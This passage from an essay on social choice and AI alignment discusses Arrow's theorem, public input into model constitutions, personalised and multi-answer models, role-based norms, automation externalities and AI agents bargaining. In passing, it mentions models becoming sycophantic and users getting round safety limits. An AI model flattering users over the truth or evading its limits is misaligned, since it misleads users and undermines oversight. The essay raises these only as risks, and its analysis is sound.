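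Agreement also varied with the criterion. The signal was roughly twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony, perhaps because it is easier to check whether text is where the prompt asked for it than whether colours go well together. However, each group had only five people, so the cycles may reflect the group size as much as any real conflict of taste.

### What the public has agreed on

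Voters may split 51 to 49 on every pair of options without the majorities forming a cycle. Majority voting would then give a full ordering, while Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering, which needs near-universal agreement, would rank none of the pairs. Exercises that ask the public how AI should behave give more direct evidence of whether people agree that widely.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution, or list of principles, for a language model. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Most participants agreed on most statements, but Polis identified two groups with different patterns of opinion.

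The organisers chose statements that had support in both groups, scoring each one by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 95% and 20% scores only 0.19. Statements about whether to put the common good before individual liberty divided people, so the method left them out of the constitution, much as a partial ordering leaves disputed pairs unranked.

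Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's constitution, which overlapped with the company's own by about half. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and its abilities were similar. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Agreement on separate statements does not guarantee agreement on the whole list. The political scientist Steven Brams and his colleagues Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker described how votes on separate questions can produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose that 13 people vote on three principles:

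- Three people support only principles 1 and 2, three support only 1 and 3, and three support only 2 and 3.
- Three people support a single principle, a different one each.
- One person supports none.

Each of the three principles passes by seven votes to six, yet nobody supports them all. Higher thresholds make this less likely but do not rule it out. Ten principles could each have 90% support even if nobody accepted all ten, as long as a different tenth of the population rejected each one.

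In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible model responses and explain their choices. It compared the results with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and reported that the two largely agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some suggested changes and declined others. The participants' role was advisory, and changes to the document affect users only if OpenAI trains its models to follow them.

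Some research datasets aim to record disagreement instead of resolving it. For the PRISM dataset (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated their responses. Which models rated highest depended on which people the researchers sampled. The Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The paper introducing it reports that people's preferences varied more than the responses of 21 leading models did. If all the available responses reflect similar values, raters cannot express a preference for different ones, and the developer may mistake the lack of choice for agreement.

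### From principles to cases

People who accept the same principle may apply it differently. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that principles written as plain text give a system too little guidance in new situations. One of their examples is a moderation system that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The people who approved a rule against slurs may never have considered this. Two people may also both endorse free speech and human dignity but disagree about which should prevail when someone posts an insult.

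Edelman and colleagues' argument includes no measurements, but Zhu and colleagues' study provides a small measured example. Its designers also labelled each image as having no hallucination, a minor one (something that departed from the intention but was still related) or a major one (something unrelated to the prompt). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two groups' agreement was only 0.14 and 0.17. Most of the disagreement was between "none" and "minor", so the designers agreed more about serious failures than these scores suggest. Still, although all ten designers had the same written definitions, the share of images that each labelled as major hallucinations ranged from 3% to 26%.

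Asking people to judge specific responses, as OpenAI did, avoids some of this problem, but only for the cases those people see. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to extend people's judgments to new responses, new prompts and people the developer never asked. Choosing participants who represent a country's adults does not ensure that the survey's cases represent the situations in which those adults will use the system. Participants may split evenly on a case the survey left out, even if 95% of them agree on every case it included.

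## Whether narrower systems escape the theorems

People may agree more easily in a small group, or about one kind of case, than in a whole country about everything. Mishra's proposal for narrow alignment relies on this. He expects a "family" of models, each aligned for a particular task or group, instead of one model aligned with everybody. One of his examples is a conversational agent that avoids racist speech, "suitably defined". The developer has to communicate this preference explicitly during training, and nobody should expect the agent to be aligned on matters the training left out, such as gender, nationality or politics.

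"Narrow" can mean that a system has fewer users, that it performs fewer tasks, or that it serves only one person. A system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. For example, a program that allocates kidneys performs only one task but serves every patient on the waiting list.

### Fewer users

Arrow's theorem applies with as few as two people and three options. Suppose a tutoring program serves two students, who rank three possible responses A > B > C and B > C > A. Majority voting ties A with B and A with C. A full ordering with those ties would also have to rank B and C equally, yet both students prefer B to C. If a third student joins and ranks the responses C > A > B, the majority preferences form a cycle.

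Serving a smaller group helps only if its members have more similar preferences. If the developer divides the hundred voters in Mishra's profile into their three blocs and gives each bloc its own model, everyone in a bloc agrees and each model has a full ordering to follow. But if she divides the voters by school, and every school contains the same 30%, 45% and 25% mix of blocs, she faces the original cycle in each school. A real classroom is more like the second case, because schools group students by age and neighbourhood, not by their views on acceptable language.

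Each new question also makes it harder to form groups of people with similar preferences. Three responses can be ranked in six ways without ties, so five prompts with three responses each allow 7,776 combinations of rankings. Many combinations will be rare, since people's opinions on different questions tend to be correlated. Still, a general-purpose model answers so many prompts that a group whose members agreed on everything might contain only one person.

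By the same arithmetic, a model that suits the majority on every question may suit hardly anyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and points out that a person can be in the minority on several such matters at once. If people divided 60 to 40 on ten unrelated matters, only about 0.6% would be in the majority on all ten.

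### Fewer tasks

Narrowing the task can remove the problem if it leaves only two options. When a filter can only block a message or let it through, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.

When a narrow task has more options, people may still be able to place them on a common line. Suppose a school has to choose between a filter that blocks only slurs, one that also blocks hostile stereotypes, and one that blocks every mention of race. If the students differ only in how strict they want the filter to be, their preferences are single-peaked and the median student's favourite beats each alternative in a majority vote. A vote could then supply the definition that Mishra's example needs. It could still fail if some students ranked the middle option last, perhaps because they think a partial filter gives a false sense of security.

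Other narrow tasks involve conflicts of value that can't be placed on a common line. Suppose three doctors must decide whether kidneys should go first to the sickest patient, the patient likely to gain the most years of life, or the patient who has waited longest. If each doctor holds a different one of the three rankings in Mishra's profile, their majority preferences form a cycle, however specialised the program is. A hiring system that picks three of ten applicants for interview can produce 120 shortlists, and the managers who use it may disagree about how to weigh experience, potential and fairness.

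AlphaFold is LaCroix's example of an easy case. Its task is narrow, but the case is also easy because biologists agree on what would make a predicted protein structure correct and can compare predictions with experiments. The doctors have no similar test for a correct allocation rule.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly accepts a single numerical reward in narrow contexts that do not involve sharp practical or moral dilemmas. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, for example, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A mistaken reward can still lead to bad results in these contexts, but a system with limited scope will not reliably cause unintended effects elsewhere.

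The paper also warns that a reward model learned in one context is unlikely to work in another. A developer could train separate models and let users switch between modes, but this only combines several narrow solutions. Someone still has to decide which mode applies when, for example, a student asks a homework assistant whether party X is fascist.

### One user

Giving each user a separate system seems to avoid aggregation, since each person decides what her own system produces. She is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but only over that system's outputs, so she overrules nobody.

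An outcome can be treated as a list of which response each person receives. With Mishra's hundred voters and three responses, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible lists. If everyone cares only about their own response, the list that gives all the voters their first choices is at least as good for each of them as any other, so society can choose it without ranking the rest. The system escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up unrestricted domain, since it assumes that nobody has preferences about what other people receive.

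Tailoring outputs to each user can help a lot. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, users want summaries of different lengths. The medium summary beats each of the other two by majority vote, but its average score is 1. The best single length averages 1.33, while giving each user the length she likes best averages 3.

The assumption fails where people are affected by one another's outputs or care about them, as Prude and Lewd did in Sen's theorem. It also doesn't apply to outputs that people have to share, such as a hospital's decision about which patient gets a kidney.

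A personal system also may not serve its user, because the company that operates it may want to keep her engaged or sell her things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) examines whether a market can solve this problem. In its model, providers commit to rules for how their AI will converse, and these rules can differ from user to user. The paper proves that if the interests of users and providers satisfy a certain condition, every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model in every equilibrium, even if no provider is aligned with any user.

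If providers must offer everyone the same anonymous model, the guarantee requires a stronger condition and further assumptions. Personalisation therefore makes it easier for competition to protect users. Whether a market with only a few large providers meets either condition is an empirical question. The guarantee also covers only users, not other people affected by their conversations.

### Conflict within one person

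Even a single user may not have a full ordering. Suppose a student ranks three explanations 1 > 2 > 3 on accuracy, 2 > 3 > 1 on clarity, and 3 > 1 > 2 on brevity. If she prefers whichever of two explanations is better on most criteria, she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

Arrow's theorem applies here with criteria in place of voters. If the student's overall ranking depends only on how each criterion ranks the explanations, and it has to satisfy his other conditions, one criterion must always prevail. But she can avoid this result more easily than a society can, because she may know how much accuracy she would give up for a clearer explanation, and weighing her own priorities is less controversial than comparing one person's utility with another's.

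May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used an experiment to argue that such conflicts matter in practice. He asked students to compare hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and some preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. He thought this and other evidence suggested that in many economic situations, utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately.

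Choices between gambles can also produce cycles. Consider three lotteries, each of which pays one of three prizes with equal probability:

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

Lotteries A, B and C all pay 5 on average. When one prize is drawn from each of two lotteries, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Because they chose lotteries that might produce cycles, their result does not show how common cycles are in everyday choices.

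Researchers still dispute how often people really hold cyclic preferences. Someone who changes her mind between questions or makes a careless choice can give cyclic answers without ever having a cyclic preference. Many people who notice a cycle in their own choices want to correct it. For short, simple tasks, such as the designers' comparisons of four images in Zhu and colleagues' study, it may be accurate enough to assume that each user has a full ordering.

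It is less plausible for an assistant that helps someone over many years. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, a person may find some options incomparable, and her preferences may change. When they change because she has learned something, the system could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones if they changed because she adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment.

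Suppose a user asks her assistant in January to keep her off a social network, and in March asks it to help her sign up again. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. If it aims only to satisfy her current preferences, it risks steering them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Treating her January and March selves as separate voters would bring back the problem of weighing their preferences against each other.

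### The case for personal models

Gârbacea argues that developers should accept these difficulties and train models on personal preferences instead of aggregated ones. She uses Arrow's theorem only as a "conceptual motivation", because it concerns rankings of separate options whereas RLHF optimises a continuous reward. Her main claim is that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values, and that an average can represent no actual group of users.

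According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a central standard works well for objective tasks, such as answering factual questions, and in domains where people largely agree. In subjective domains, such as career advice or social dilemmas, models trained to a central standard often take a stance that may not suit the user. The paper also cites studies in which models poorly reflected some demographic groups' opinions even when researchers explicitly prompted them to represent those groups, so a developer cannot assume that naming a group in the prompt is enough.

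Gârbacea's paper takes its main performance figure from LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a person's past writing and ratings to tailor its output. Personalised models outperformed non-personalised ones by 15–30% across its tasks. This is good evidence that personal data helps a model imitate someone's style or predict her ratings, but much weaker evidence about disputes over values, where a model may correctly predict what a user wants to hear and still serve her badly.

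Developers can personalise a model by putting the user's preferences or past conversations in the prompt, which requires no further training. But long histories have to be shortened to fit, and Gârbacea thinks that prompts change surface behaviour more easily than underlying reasoning. Developers can instead train a small set of extra parameters for each user and leave the main model unchanged. One existing system serves thousands of these add-ons on a single graphics processor.

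Shirali and colleagues are less optimistic about the cost, at least of training a separate reward model for each person. They add that a developer needs a single policy for everybody when she cannot tell which type of user she has, and may prefer one when a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The falling cost of add-ons weakens their objection about cost but not the other two.

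Gârbacea describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement because it helps people with minority preferences without making the model worse for the majority. That is true of the length of a summary, but her discussion of risks shows that it is not true in general. If every model confirms its user's beliefs, citizens, including those who never wanted a personalised model, may lose the common information they need for public debate. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that the mechanisms that let a model adapt to different cultures can also make it sycophantic, so that it puts the user's gratification ahead of the truth. The same mechanisms could let malicious users get round safety limits.

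Giving everyone the same model also has social effects. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in neutral essays on contested questions. A developer who rejects personalisation to protect public debate may therefore narrow that debate in another way.

### Who sets the limits

Gârbacea's answer to these risks is "bounded personalization", in which users can change some of a model's behaviour but not all of it:

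| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties |

The safeguards include telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. The dividing principle is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or affects others. But this principle does not explain the universal limits Gârbacea also wants on content that could harm the user herself. Those limits need a separate justification, perhaps that people in a crisis may ask for things they would later regret.

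The boundary between questions of fact and questions of value is open to dispute, and whoever classifies a question decides whether it needs a social choice. If "party X is fascist" is a question of fact, every user should get the same answer, and the developer has to choose that answer even though the raters disagree. If it is a question of values, rater A and rater B might each get an answer that suits them, provided the safeguards are in place.

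Gârbacea proposes to set the limits through transparent deliberation and processes that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. This is reasonable, but it means that personalisation does not replace social alignment. People must still choose the universal limits together, and with three or more options their majorities could cycle. This choice may be easier than ranking every possible output, because there are fewer options and people can often arrange them from lenient to strict.

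The leading companies have mostly developed general-purpose models that customers can adjust, rather than the family of separate models that Mishra expected. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Users can change defaults such as tone and format, but they can't override a rule that OpenAI or the business has set at a higher level of authority.

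Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. Businesses can adjust the model's defaults and decide how much their users may change, within bounds that Anthropic sets. A short list of prohibitions applies whatever anyone asks. Under both documents, a private company makes the final decision about the limits that apply to everyone. The companies' public consultations fall well short of the contestable process Gârbacea has in mind, since the companies can choose not to adopt the results.

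### Several answers from one model

Personalisation requires a system to learn what each user wants. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, suggest that one model could instead give several answers to each prompt and let the user pick the one she likes best.

They compare a model that gives k answers with a rival that gives one. The model wins with a user if she likes at least one of its answers as much as the rival's. Its win rate is the probability that it wins with a randomly drawn user. A model has (k, f(k))-robust alignment if its win rate is at least f(k) on every prompt against any such rival. A family of models, one for each k, achieves *asymptotic universal alignment* if f(k) approaches 100% as k grows.

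Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there is a policy that, when the developer draws k answers from it independently, wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This gives 50% for one answer, 75% for three and 90% for nine. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster approach to 100% in general. The proof of the guarantee is short:

1. Imagine a game with k + 1 players, each of whom draws an answer from a policy of their choice. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that player's answer to all the others.
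2. The game is symmetric, so it has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy. Each user can strictly prefer at most one answer to all the rest, and every player has the same chance, so nobody's payoff exceeds 1/(k + 1).
3. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy. Any rival that faces k answers from the equilibrium policy therefore wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and the k answers win the rest.

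In Mishra's profile, a model that shows two answers per prompt and always picks responses 1 and 2 wins at least 75% of the time, because a rival that offers response 3 wins only with the bloc of 25. If the model instead draws its two answers at random, with probabilities of about 32%, 41% and 27% for responses 1, 2 and 3, it wins about 82% of the time against any rival. This exceeds the guaranteed 67% because the model may show the same response as the rival, and such ties count in its favour. Showing all three responses gives everyone their first choice, so the theorem is useful only when there are far more possible answers than anyone would read.

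Drawing more answers from an ordinary model may not help. Suppose that 51% of users prefer A to B and 49% prefer B. Nash learning from human feedback produces A every time, so its win rate against B stays at 51% however many answers the developer draws. A policy that produces A and B equally often wins at least 87% of the time with two draws. Cai and Zheng therefore recommend training the model from the start for the number of answers it will show.

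The guarantee covers users with full preference orderings and users who choose probabilistically according to a generalised Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that the user, or software acting for her, picks the best answer. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that users may not want to read many answers and that automatic selection can go wrong. If the developer designs a policy for nine answers but the user reads only three, the guarantee falls from 90% to 30%. A policy designed for three would have guaranteed 75%. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models, so nobody yet knows how closely a trained model would approach these figures.

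Even if the method works as intended, it is "universal" only in a limited sense. With nine answers, up to 10% of users may prefer the rival's answer on any prompt, and the definition allows them to be the same people every time. The definition also requires the model to show, at least sometimes, any answer that more than 10% of users like best, even if it is false or dangerous. A developer could remove such answers before applying the theorem, but she would then need the same universal limits as Gârbacea.

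Cai and Zheng's model leaves the choice of answer to each user and never has to rank the answers for society, so their result does not contradict Arrow's theorem. This approach works only where people can choose separately. Showing a few different answers may be simpler than building a profile of the user when the task is a poem or a summary, but it would give a hospital allocating a kidney several incompatible instructions.

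### Norms for a role

A system can also have a narrow role without taking its goals only from its users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes to align each system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants should avoid harmful language. This proposal is very different from Mishra's, because the standards for a hiring system would have to be acceptable to applicants as well as to the managers who use it. Even a system with a narrow role would then aim at social alignment.

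The paper argues that RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers often ask raters whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would enjoy reading it, so the raters are judging whether it meets a standard. On this view, when most raters overlook a demeaning stereotype, their votes are poor evidence of whether the response is harmless, and the developer may have good reason to give more weight to the people it demeans.

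The right way to combine judgments can therefore depend on the question. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted short stories. A developer who wants to know what would please users can count their answers equally, but if she wants to know what the model should do, she might give copyright holders a veto. The veto deliberately departs from majority preference, and she would have to defend it by giving the reasons for protecting authors.

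For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant recognises that it may not know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It respects her deeper values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating her. It also refuses to harm other people directly. This standard would not settle whether to follow the January request or the March one, but it gives the assistant a better aim than maximising whatever the user wants at the moment. The assistant might remind her of what she said in January and let her decide.

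Role-based standards weaken premise 2 of the argument, because the social goal no longer comes straight from people's preferences. But they do not guarantee agreement, since doctors, patients and taxpayers who negotiate a kidney allocation rule may hold the same cyclic preferences over the proposed standards as over the allocations.

One reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is that developers could use standards people would hypothetically agree on, which avoids the need for actual negotiations. The dispute then shifts to predictions of what people would agree to, and the developer may well be the one making them. A more convincing reply in the paper is that people can agree on a limited set of standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible consequence. Many standards only rule things out, so they need only a partial ordering.

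The paper also notes that failure to agree does little harm when a system hardly affects anyone besides its users, because each party can run its own system. This is true of homework assistants and holiday planners. Patients who disagree about how to allocate kidneys cannot each run their own system, so some institution needs the authority to set the rule when negotiation fails.

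## What direct alignment leaves to law and politics

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people who never chose to use it. Reddy still recommends direct alignment, and expects "our pre-existing liberal framework" to deal with these externalities. Courts, regulators and legislatures would have to protect everyone whose interests the operator ignores.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt objects to aligning an AI agent only with a single user, because this ignores third parties and might embolden people who want to misuse the agent. Human agents raise the same problem, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the law of agency covers how agents affect third parties as well as whether they serve the people who appointed them.

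### Job losses as an externality

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites CNBC reports for both cases.

These accounts may be inaccurate, since a chief executive may prefer to credit AI with job cuts he would have made anyway. If they are accurate, the systems served their operators, while the people who lost their jobs lost income. How much they lost depends on how soon they found other work and what it paid. The cuts alone do not make the systems socially misaligned in Korinek and Balwit's sense, since society might judge the benefits to be larger than the losses.

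Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show with a mathematical model how such decisions could leave everyone worse off. When a firm replaces a worker, it saves money, but the worker then spends less, and part of that lost spending would have gone to the firm's competitors. Let s be the saving per automated task, ℓ the sales the whole industry loses per automated task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, which is more than the share that would maximize the firms' joint profit, (s − ℓ)/k.

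In one of their illustrations, AI does a task for 30% of the worker's wage, so s is 70% of a wage. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 35% of a wage. With k equal to one wage, the results are as follows:

| Number of firms | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit | Tax per task that closes the gap |
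|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | None |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5% of a wage |
| 7 | 65% | 35% | 30% of a wage |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | 35% of a wage |

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven firms, workers and owners are both worse off than if every firm had automated less, yet no firm gains by automating less on its own. Of the six policies they consider, only a tax on each automated task solves the problem completely. A tax on profits does not change how much firms automate, because the choice that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the 80% it keeps after a 20% tax. A universal basic income raises everyone's living standards but does not change how much firms automate either, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs.

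The model shows how this harm can arise in a single, deliberately simplified industry, but it does not establish that real firms automate too much. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

### Korinek and Balwit's instruments

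Korinek and Balwit also suggest taxing excessive automation and giving the revenue to workers who lose their jobs. They prefer taxes to bans for activities that do some good but that operators would otherwise overdo. For example, tracking people intrudes on their privacy but can be useful to them, so a tax or fee might reduce it to a more desirable level.

They would have legislatures ban the most harmful uses outright, as campaigners want for weapons that kill without human oversight. Legislatures can also set minimum standards, such as safety requirements, or give the people harmed a right to sue.

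These measures all depend on knowing what harm a system does. An operator may not know, and may have little reason to find out. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose AI impact assessments, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments often require before someone builds a highway or oil pipeline. Governments could make them compulsory for public projects and for any system with broad enough effects on society, and other operators could carry them out voluntarily. An assessment of Mark's engagement model might have predicted the polarisation, but it would not have obliged him to change the model.

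Informal norms can influence operators without legislation. Employees may refuse to build a system they consider unethical, and customers may stop buying from the company. Korinek and Balwit think that economists underestimate this pressure, but also that it is not enough in a complex society. A corporation does not feel shame, so informal norms affect it only through the people who work for it, invest in it or buy from it.

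Existing norms may also fail to cover what AI makes possible. When surveillance required many hours of human work, governments reserved it for important targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been unnecessary. AI can now watch large numbers of people with little human work, so Korinek and Balwit argue that new legal limits have become necessary. Where no such limits exist, an operator can cause this kind of harm without breaking any rule.

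### Norms for operators and norms for AI

Until recently, societies governed AI entirely by imposing norms on operators and holding them responsible for their systems. A civilian may not kill people, for example, so she may not program a robot to kill them either. Korinek and Balwit call this arrangement "social alignment by extension", and say that it is sufficient under two conditions:

- The operator complies perfectly with social norms.
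- The AI system is perfectly aligned with the operator.

Even then, the system is only as well aligned with society as the norms that the operator follows.

If either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit recommend imposing norms on the AI system itself. Suppose a bank cares only about profit and does not mind discriminating. Bias was hard to establish when individual loan officers made the decisions, but a regulator can test an algorithm on many applications and require it to meet a standard. If the second condition fails, as with Ted's hiring software, the same kind of standard can help a well-meaning operator avoid unintended harm.

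Someone still has to enforce a norm for AI, because an operator who controls a system may be able to remove its restrictions. Rules for AI therefore supplement rules for operators and cannot replace them. Rules for AI also have to take precedence over what the user wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that the authority of the person an agent serves "never supersedes the law", so a system that follows this principle is not aligned only with its user.

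Developers also need to translate legal principles into technical requirements. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls for principles such as fairness to be linked more clearly to specific design choices that people can analyse formally. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide one such link by setting limits on harm to individuals or groups, though they leave open who should choose those limits.

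### Whether the law only moves the problem

The central objection to Reddy's proposal is that laws and norms are themselves social choices. If Arrow's theorem prevents society from giving a general AI reliable goals, it should also prevent society from reliably choosing the laws meant to restrain directly aligned systems.

Suppose Mishra's hundred voters are legislators deciding whether to require an impact assessment for Mark's engagement model (option 1), tax the model (option 2), or ban it (option 3). The bloc of 25 wants a ban but prefers an assessment to a tax, because its members think a tax would let the company buy permission to do harm. The other two blocs rank the options as before, so the majorities cycle: an assessment beats a tax, a tax beats a ban, and a ban beats an assessment.

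The automation tax raises the same difficulty. The 35% in the table maximises profits, with no separate weight on workers' incomes. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a planner who gave those incomes 20% of the weight and profits 80% would want firms to automate only 17.5% of tasks. If she gave workers' incomes a third of the weight or more, she would want no automation. Economists can calculate the tax once they know the weight, but people who disagree about the weight will also disagree about the tax.

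Legislatures and courts do not need a full social ordering. A legislature can vote on a bill without ranking all possible laws. A court normally decides whether one party has a valid claim against another. Because there are only two possible verdicts, majority votes among its judges cannot cycle. Legislators can amend a law that works badly, voters can remove the people who passed it, and a higher court can correct a lower one.

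Taking questions one at a time does not remove the legislators' cycle, and whoever arranges the votes can still decide the result. But that person holds a public office, the votes are on record, and the losing side can try again after the next election. On this reply, therefore, the law is a fair way to make decisions when people disagree, whether or not the result expresses a coherent will of society.

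Korinek and Balwit come close to this position. They rely on governance where there is no clear social preference, and on democratic processes to correct an operator who misreads society. But they do not explain how governance can establish a preference when majorities cycle.

### Whether the reply rescues a general AI

If a legislature can govern without a full social ordering, a general AI can follow the legislature's decisions without one. It could obey existing laws, change its behaviour when they change, and refer important open questions to people with the authority to answer them. Defenders of direct alignment who rely on partial, revisable laws to control externalities cannot consistently reject social alignment on the grounds that society has no full ordering.

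*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an online essay about existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a proposal called Law-Informed AI, in which a system learns society's values from legislation, regulations, court opinions and feedback from legal experts. The essay calls for humans alone to run democratic processes and settle conflicts, and for AI systems to be updated regularly to reflect the results.

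The comparison with legislatures and courts has limits. A court hears both sides of a particular dispute, and judges may interpret the same law differently until a higher court decides. A widely used AI model applies one interpretation everywhere at once, perhaps before any court has considered the question. Its developer also lacks a judge's public authority and a legislator's accountability to voters.

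Another difference is speed. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* accepts that human welfare can rise over time without a coherent social welfare function. Societies have often had decades or centuries to deal with the failures and contradictions of their institutions, and these problems frequently stayed local. But the paper warns that AGI could expose unresolved conflicts faster than institutions can adapt.

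The reply therefore supports a modest kind of social alignment, in which a general AI follows what society has already decided and leaves some questions open. This kind of alignment helps less with urgent new questions, where the AI has to act before society can decide them. Direct alignment has the same weakness, because slow institutions are no better at restraining millions of systems that each serve a different operator.

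### Letting personal agents bargain

Another response is to reduce the number of questions society has to decide. Seb Krier (2025) proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that everyone have a personal AI agent that negotiates with other people's agents over externalities. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

He builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) explains that, under Coase's theorem, rational people will reach an optimal distribution of resources by themselves if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement.

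Krier gives the example of a delivery truck whose fumes harm a child with asthma. Suppose the fumes cost the street's residents $5 and a detour costs the delivery company $3. If the residents have a right to clean air, the company takes the detour because it costs less than compensating them. If the company has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it $4 to go another way. The truck avoids the street in both cases, but who pays depends on who holds the right.

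Negotiating over every truck would cost people far more than $5 in time and trouble. Krier expects AI agents to do it for almost nothing and to form coalitions instantly, so that 10,000 residents could name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also predicts that they will dramatically reduce transaction costs. Obadia (2026) imagines agents negotiating as people's faithful representatives in a thesis written for a research programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

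Such bargains need no social ranking, because each person's agent accepts or rejects an offer. But easy negotiation does not guarantee a good agreement. Suppose noise costs a resident $20, and she thinks its value to a company is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If she can make only one offer, she does best to demand $60 for allowing the noise. The company would accept 40% of the time, although a deal could benefit both sides 80% of the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that such failures come from private information and strategic incentives, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

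Krier proposes that homeowners tell a shared bargaining system the lowest payment they would accept to allow, for example, an ugly new building. The system then makes the developer a single offer, and every homeowner receives the same price. He argues that this removes the incentive to exaggerate. However, if every homeowner must agree, the price must be at least the highest minimum reported, so the homeowner who reports it could gain by overstating it. Krier also suggests other ways to discourage excessive demands, such as taxing people on the value they claim for their property.

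Taxes on externalities also work less well when people are uncertain or disagree about the cost of the harm. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) suggests payments that depend on how far each participant's behaviour departs from the market average and on an outcome that everyone can observe later. These payments don't require people to reveal private information. To use them for an effect such as polarisation, though, people would first have to agree on how to measure it.

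Job losses are a harder case for bargaining. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a case in which every worker has an AI agent. If the agents win severance pay that covers only part of the lost income, the firm automates less, but it still ignores most of the sales its competitors lose as a result. The competing firms could agree to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement. A binding agreement among only some of them would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it.

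Some readers of Krier's essay raised further objections in comments published by the Cosmos Institute. One pointed out that transaction costs can be useful. When AI makes it easy to send out hundreds of tailored job applications, employers learn less from each one about how much the applicant wants the job. Another argued that a company may have no interest in using computing power to bargain with individual consumers. A third worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system.

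### Unequal agents and unequal starting points

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence on what happens when one side has a better agent. In December 2025, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without human intervention. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

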